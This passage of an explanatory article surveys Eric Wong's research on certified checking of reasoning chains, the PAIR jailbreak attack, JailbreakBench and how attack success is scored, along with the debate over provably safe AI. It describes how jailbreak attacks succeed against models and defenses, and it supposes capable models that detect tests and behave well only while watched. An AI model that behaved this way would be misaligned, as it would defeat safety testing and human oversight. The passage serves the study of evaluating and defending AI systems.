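Mistakes in such reasoning carry over into later steps. DebugML, the blog of Wong's research group, gives the example of a problem about a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The correct answer, the numerator, is 14. A model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic slip and gets 5x = 9x − 20, then concludes that x = 5. That last step follows from the one before it, so a checker that takes the earlier steps as given will approve it.

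ARES avoids this by admitting a step as evidence only to the extent that it has passed the check itself. It treats the facts given in the problem as premises and uses an entailment model, usually another language model, to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. The procedure runs many times in parallel:

1. Start with the given facts.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the current premises support the next step.
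3. Add the step to the premises with that probability, or else leave it out.
4. Continue to the end of the chain.

A step's score is its average support over all the runs. In one of You and colleagues' examples, a chain uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive "SG" and then a real rule to get from "SG" to "C6". A checker that accepted all the earlier steps gave the second derivation 1.00, while ARES gave it 0.00 because "SG" had never become a premise.

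The exact score would require averaging over every possible combination of earlier steps, and the number of combinations doubles with each step. Sampling gives an estimate, and the theorem says how many runs are enough. If m is the number of steps to check, ε the largest acceptable error in a score and δ the acceptable chance that any score misses by more than that, then:

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

This follows from a standard result. An average of N independent values between 0 and 1 is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²), and with m steps, the chance that at least one step's average is off by that much is at most m times as large. For ten steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the number of runs N is log(400)/0.02, or about 300. You et al. use 265, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Longer chains need only slightly more runs, about 380 for 50 steps, but halving the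 acceptable error quadruples the number.

Unlike the SmoothLLM certificate, the ARES certificate requires no assumption about an attacker. It holds for every reasoning chain and every entailment model. But it guarantees only that the estimate is close to the score the same entailment model would produce with unlimited sampling. If that model assigns a high probability to a false step following from the premises, ARES will give the step a high score, and more runs will only make the wrong score more precise. With a model that always outputs 0 or 1, ARES needs just one run, whether or not the outputs are correct. ARES also assumes that the starting facts are true.

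Weiqiu You and colleagues' results show how much depends on the entailment model. They measured error detection with macro-F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms into one score and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. The table compares ARES with the best of the seven other methods on each dataset, using two language models to judge entailment.

| Dataset | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best other, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best other, Qwen3-4B |
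|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 58.9 | 51.7 | 60.1 |

ARES averages 72.1 when GPT-4o-mini judges entailment and about 59 when the smaller Qwen3-4B does, although the statistical guarantee is the same for both. Its large advantage is on ClaimTrees, an artificial dataset that You and colleagues built to contain errors that spread. There, ARES stays at 89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fall to between 30 and 40. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, ARES roughly matches the best alternative with GPT-4o-mini and trails it with Qwen3-4B.

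The guarantee also contributes little to these scores. The benefit comes mostly from keeping doubtful steps out of the premises. When You and colleagues raised the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.4, ARES needed only 17 runs per step instead of 265. An error of 0.4 makes the guarantee nearly meaningless, since a reported score of 0.5 could stand for anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Yet the result fell only from 70.8 to 68.7 on DeltaBench and from 64.0 to 59.5 on PRMBench.

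You and your colleagues warn that ARES could create false confidence if the entailment model keeps missing the same kind of error, and you recommend human oversight in medicine and law. A guarantee of correctness would need a more dependable checker. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose training models to prove each answer to a verification algorithm whose soundness holds for every input. That is possible where an algorithm can check whether an answer is right, as in parts of mathematics, but nobody has such an algorithm for deciding whether a response is harmful.

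## How does Wong test safety without a proof, and what does he think may be impossible?

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, researchers attack it and measure how often the attacks succeed. The result depends on the attack as much as on the system, so a weak attack makes a weak defense look strong. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) recall that this happened often with image classifiers. Some of the defenses that stronger attacks later broke had only obscured the gradients that the usual attacks follow, which left the classifiers still vulnerable.

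Rice and her coauthors found that comparisons between defenses can mislead even when the attack stays the same. They gave a CIFAR-10 network ordinary adversarial training and tracked its error on attacked test images. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. After that, the network overfit, improving on the attacked training images while its error on the attacked test images rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Overfitting seldom does much harm in ordinary networks, so researchers were used to training for as long as possible.

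A newer algorithm called TRADES had a reported error of 43.4% against the same kind of attack, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. But that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, its error was 44.1% at the best point in training and 50.6% at the end. They concluded that adversarial training, if stopped early, could match virtually all the recent gains from algorithms meant to improve on it. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the best error was 62.7% and the final error was 85.5%.

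They picked the stopping point by looking at the test results, so 43.2% is slightly optimistic, but the TRADES figure is too, for the same reason. A stronger attack could also raise either figure.

### PAIR and JailbreakBench

Wong's work on language models includes both an attack and a way to compare attacks. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. They wanted language models to undergo "realistic stress tests" before anyone trusts them where safety is critical. Writing jailbreaks by hand takes a lot of effort, and GCG needs access to the model's internals and a huge number of queries. PAIR only needs to send prompts, and it often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries. Against Vicuna, a successful attack took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents,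 so a developer could afford to repeat the test after every change to a model.

JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, released with Wong as a coauthor, standardizes the rest of the test. It has four main parts:

- 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic
- labels for what the attacker can access, such as the model's internals or only its responses
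- fixed model settings and a common automated judge
- an archive of the prompts and responses from each attack

The archive lets other researchers check a claimed success, or score the old responses again with a better judge.

The team ran an experiment to choose the judge. Three experts labeled 200 prompts and their responses, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the team added 100 harmless examples. A judge that looks for refusal phrases matched the human labels only 56% of the time and flagged 64% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks. Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, matched the human labels 91% of the time and became the official judge. Attacks and defenses submitted to the benchmark are not allowed to use it, because they could then be tuned to its mistakes.

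According to Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Meta used PAIR in developing Llama 3, Anthropic used it to test Claude models, and Google used JailbreakBench on Gemini 1.5.

The table shows the share of the 100 behaviors for which each attack succeeded. The first column comes from the PAIR study and the others from JailbreakBench. The GCG figures for the two GPT models are for suffixes found on Vicuna. The models are now several generations old.

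| Model | PAIR, judged by Llama Guard | PAIR, judged by Llama 3 | GCG | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 69% | 80% | 89% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 71% | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 34% | 4% | 78% |

PAIR also succeeded on 73% of the behaviors with Gemini Pro and none with Claude 2.

The two PAIR columns cover the same behaviors, model versions and main attack settings. The clearest difference between them is the judge, yet the results differ by up to 20 points, and not always in the same direction. In the first study, PAIR also stopped searching once its judge classified a response as a jailbreak, so a response that was wrongly classified this way would have counted as a success.

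### What does a low attack success rate show?

Llama 2 looks almost safe in the first three columns, but the random search attack that Maksym Andriushchenko and others developed succeeded against it on 90% of the behaviors. A low success rate shows that particular attacks, with a particular budget, seldom produced a response that a particular judge counted as harmful. It is a lower limit on the best attacker's success rate. Researchers also have an upper limit for a certified image classifier, but usually not for jailbreaks.

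A model can also score well by refusing too much, and without JailbreakBench's harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

The benchmark's first tests of defenses were easier to withstand than a real attack because they reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models. Chao and colleagues warn that the results are therefore only a lower bound on how often attacks would succeed. Even so, the random search prompts succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4 protected by SmoothLLM.

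A low reported attack success rate can be poor evidence that a defense is strong, because adaptive attacks may still bypass it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks bypassed all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. Nasr and his coauthors checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring, so the high rates are firm evidence that the defenses are weak.

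Image researchers could agree on what they were measuring, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have made robustness harder to define, achieve and test. They cite the attacker's freedom, the lack of a formal definition of harm, and the difficulty of finding the strongest attacks. Attackers can use gradients to find the strongest attacks quickly on images, but gradients are much less effective on text. People still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did, so a failed automated attack was weaker evidence of robustness than it had been for images.

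They also point out that a defense may contain a filter much like the judge that scores it. In the extreme case, the defense uses the same judge and blocks every response the judge would flag, so it gets a perfect score even if the judge misses many harmful responses. JailbreakBench prevents this by banning defenses from using its official judge, but a different judge can still make similar mistakes.

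Companies can also change their models without notice. In JailbreakBench, a popular handwritten jailbreak worked for 90% of behaviors on Vicuna and none on the GPT models, probably because OpenAI had patched it. A patch protects users from that prompt, but the prompt's failure is weak evidence that the models would resist a new one.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect. A classifier has to give the right answer for every image, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They still see little hope of building defenses on principled foundations while the goal is so vague. To make scientific progress, they recommend working on narrower problems with exact definitions, a position that resembles Wong's defense of norm-bounded robustness. They consider attacks on vaguely defined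 problems worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

### Jailbreak tests in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to score an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. Averaged over the models, their version of PAIR had a success rate of 91% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 46% when scored by a trained classifier and 21% when scored by a language model that considered how specific and convincing the response was.

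The gap was even larger for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, which had a success rate of 96% by the phrase search and 2.7% by the language model. In 31 of 50 selected responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Those 31 responses contained no refusal but didn't help with the request.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

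P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when asked once. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the phrase search found at least one success for every request, and the language model judge found one for half of them.

Some of those successes may be errors, because the formula applies to a judge's mistakes too. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of a hundred. Some of Llama 2's responses were also incoherent or unrelated to the request. Still, the experiment shows why a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

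Shared benchmarks have become larger, and less about them is public. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They used 264 prompts from eleven categories of harm, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The higher figure is an average over eleven attacks, but an attacker who can try them all needs only one to work.

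Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten prompts or refused because they recognized the style of a jailbreak. The judges also tended to mislabel safe responses as unsafe. Unlike JailbreakBench, MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't copy them. As a result, outside researchers need special access to check the results. The benchmark also leaves out long conversations and systems that use tools.

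Disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak can have serious consequences. In 2026, Penn Today reported that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, then its newest models, because it feared that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an Atlantic article in which the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris disputes the evidence. Anthropic had shown her the White House report, though she said the company wasn't paying her. She thought the report described a model doing legitimate defensive work as intended.

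### Which safety problems can anyone solve?

Wong has since turned to the risk from more capable AI systems. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Eric Wong*, he writes that AI systems may soon outpace "traditional methods of manual supervision and empirical validation". His own tools, PAIR and JailbreakBench, are methods of empirical validation, so his concern applies to them too.

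Wong asks how people can control or monitor an AI system without relying on its flaws or gaps in its knowledge. If a test works only because the model doesn't detect it, a more capable model may detect the test and behave well until it is over. He writes that lasting safety mechanisms "must presume that the target AI system is highly capable", possibly more capable than the people or systems monitoring it.

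In a jailbreak test, the adversary is a user who tries to misuse a model that is supposed to refuse. Wong's question also covers a model that works against the people overseeing it, and a good score on JailbreakBench is almost no evidence about whether a model would do that.

Wong writes that researchers first need to understand "what safety problems are even possible to solve" against a highly competent adversary. He doesn't offer proof as the answer, but a proof that a problem has no solution would be useful. It would rule out a whole class of defenses, much as a certificate rules out a whole set of attacks. Like a certificate, it would depend on its assumptions. For example, a defense that is impossible against an attacker with unlimited attempts might work if someone can limit the attempts.

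He presented both kinds of result in a talk at the University of Pennsylvania on September 3, 2025. The abstract, on the ASSET Center's page for *Provable vs Impossible Trust* (2025), begins with certified explanations of reasoning, the subject of ARES, and a method of steering language models based on the theory of how they follow rules. It ends with the impossibility of monitoring certain attackers and what safety defenses should do. The guarantee in ARES involves no attacker, so certifying that property of a system doesn't contradict finding that another can't be secured.

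Wong is still working on both guarantees and tests. His CV lists a National Science Foundation grant for certified explanations that runs until 2030, and one from Schmidt Sciences for "adaptive risk evaluations" of generative AI that runs until 2027.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

Others have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the prospect of highly capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent a system becomes, it can't do what is provably impossible. Their proposal has four steps:

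1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. People, with help from AI, write an exact specification of what a program must and must not do.
3. AI writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program without a valid one.

The plan relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. One proof checker has only 300 lines of code. People could accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, because a false proof would fail the check. If the specification and the hardware are sound, this would meet Wong's condition that a safety mechanism shouldn't depend on the AI being weak or ignorant. Wong doesn't mention the proposal in his statement or in the abstract of his talk.

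Wong proved properties of trained neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful provable systems generally won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. They want AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, which can then be verified. Wong's trouble with large networks therefore doesn't refute their plan, but they need to show that such code can match what networks do. They acknowledge that the conversion may itself require AGI, in which case the safety method might arrive too late.

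Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the design of the Mars rover Perseverance's landing computer, but this couldn't guarantee defect-free hardware or a safe landing. The critics add that the most serious threats are much harder to model than a computer. To prove that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful, someone would have to predict what new sequences do in the human body, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

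Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so nobody has to verify every possible system. Some guarantees also don't require a full simulation. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't require a model of the body. But biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine would refuse many harmless new ones.

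Wong worked on a guarantee of this limited kind at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, where he built a neural network that acts as a sensor for fuel injection in truck engines. He formally verified its worst-case error using cautious estimates of the noise in the physical sensors. Engineers can measure that noise and add a margin, but the guarantee fails if the real noise exceeds the estimate.

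It is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot that must not mislead people. A true statement can mislead when taken out of context, and the developer doesn't know where a response will end up. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but the specification still has to be worked out. Users would also need to know that the proof describes the system they are using, which is hard to check when that system runs on a company's servers.
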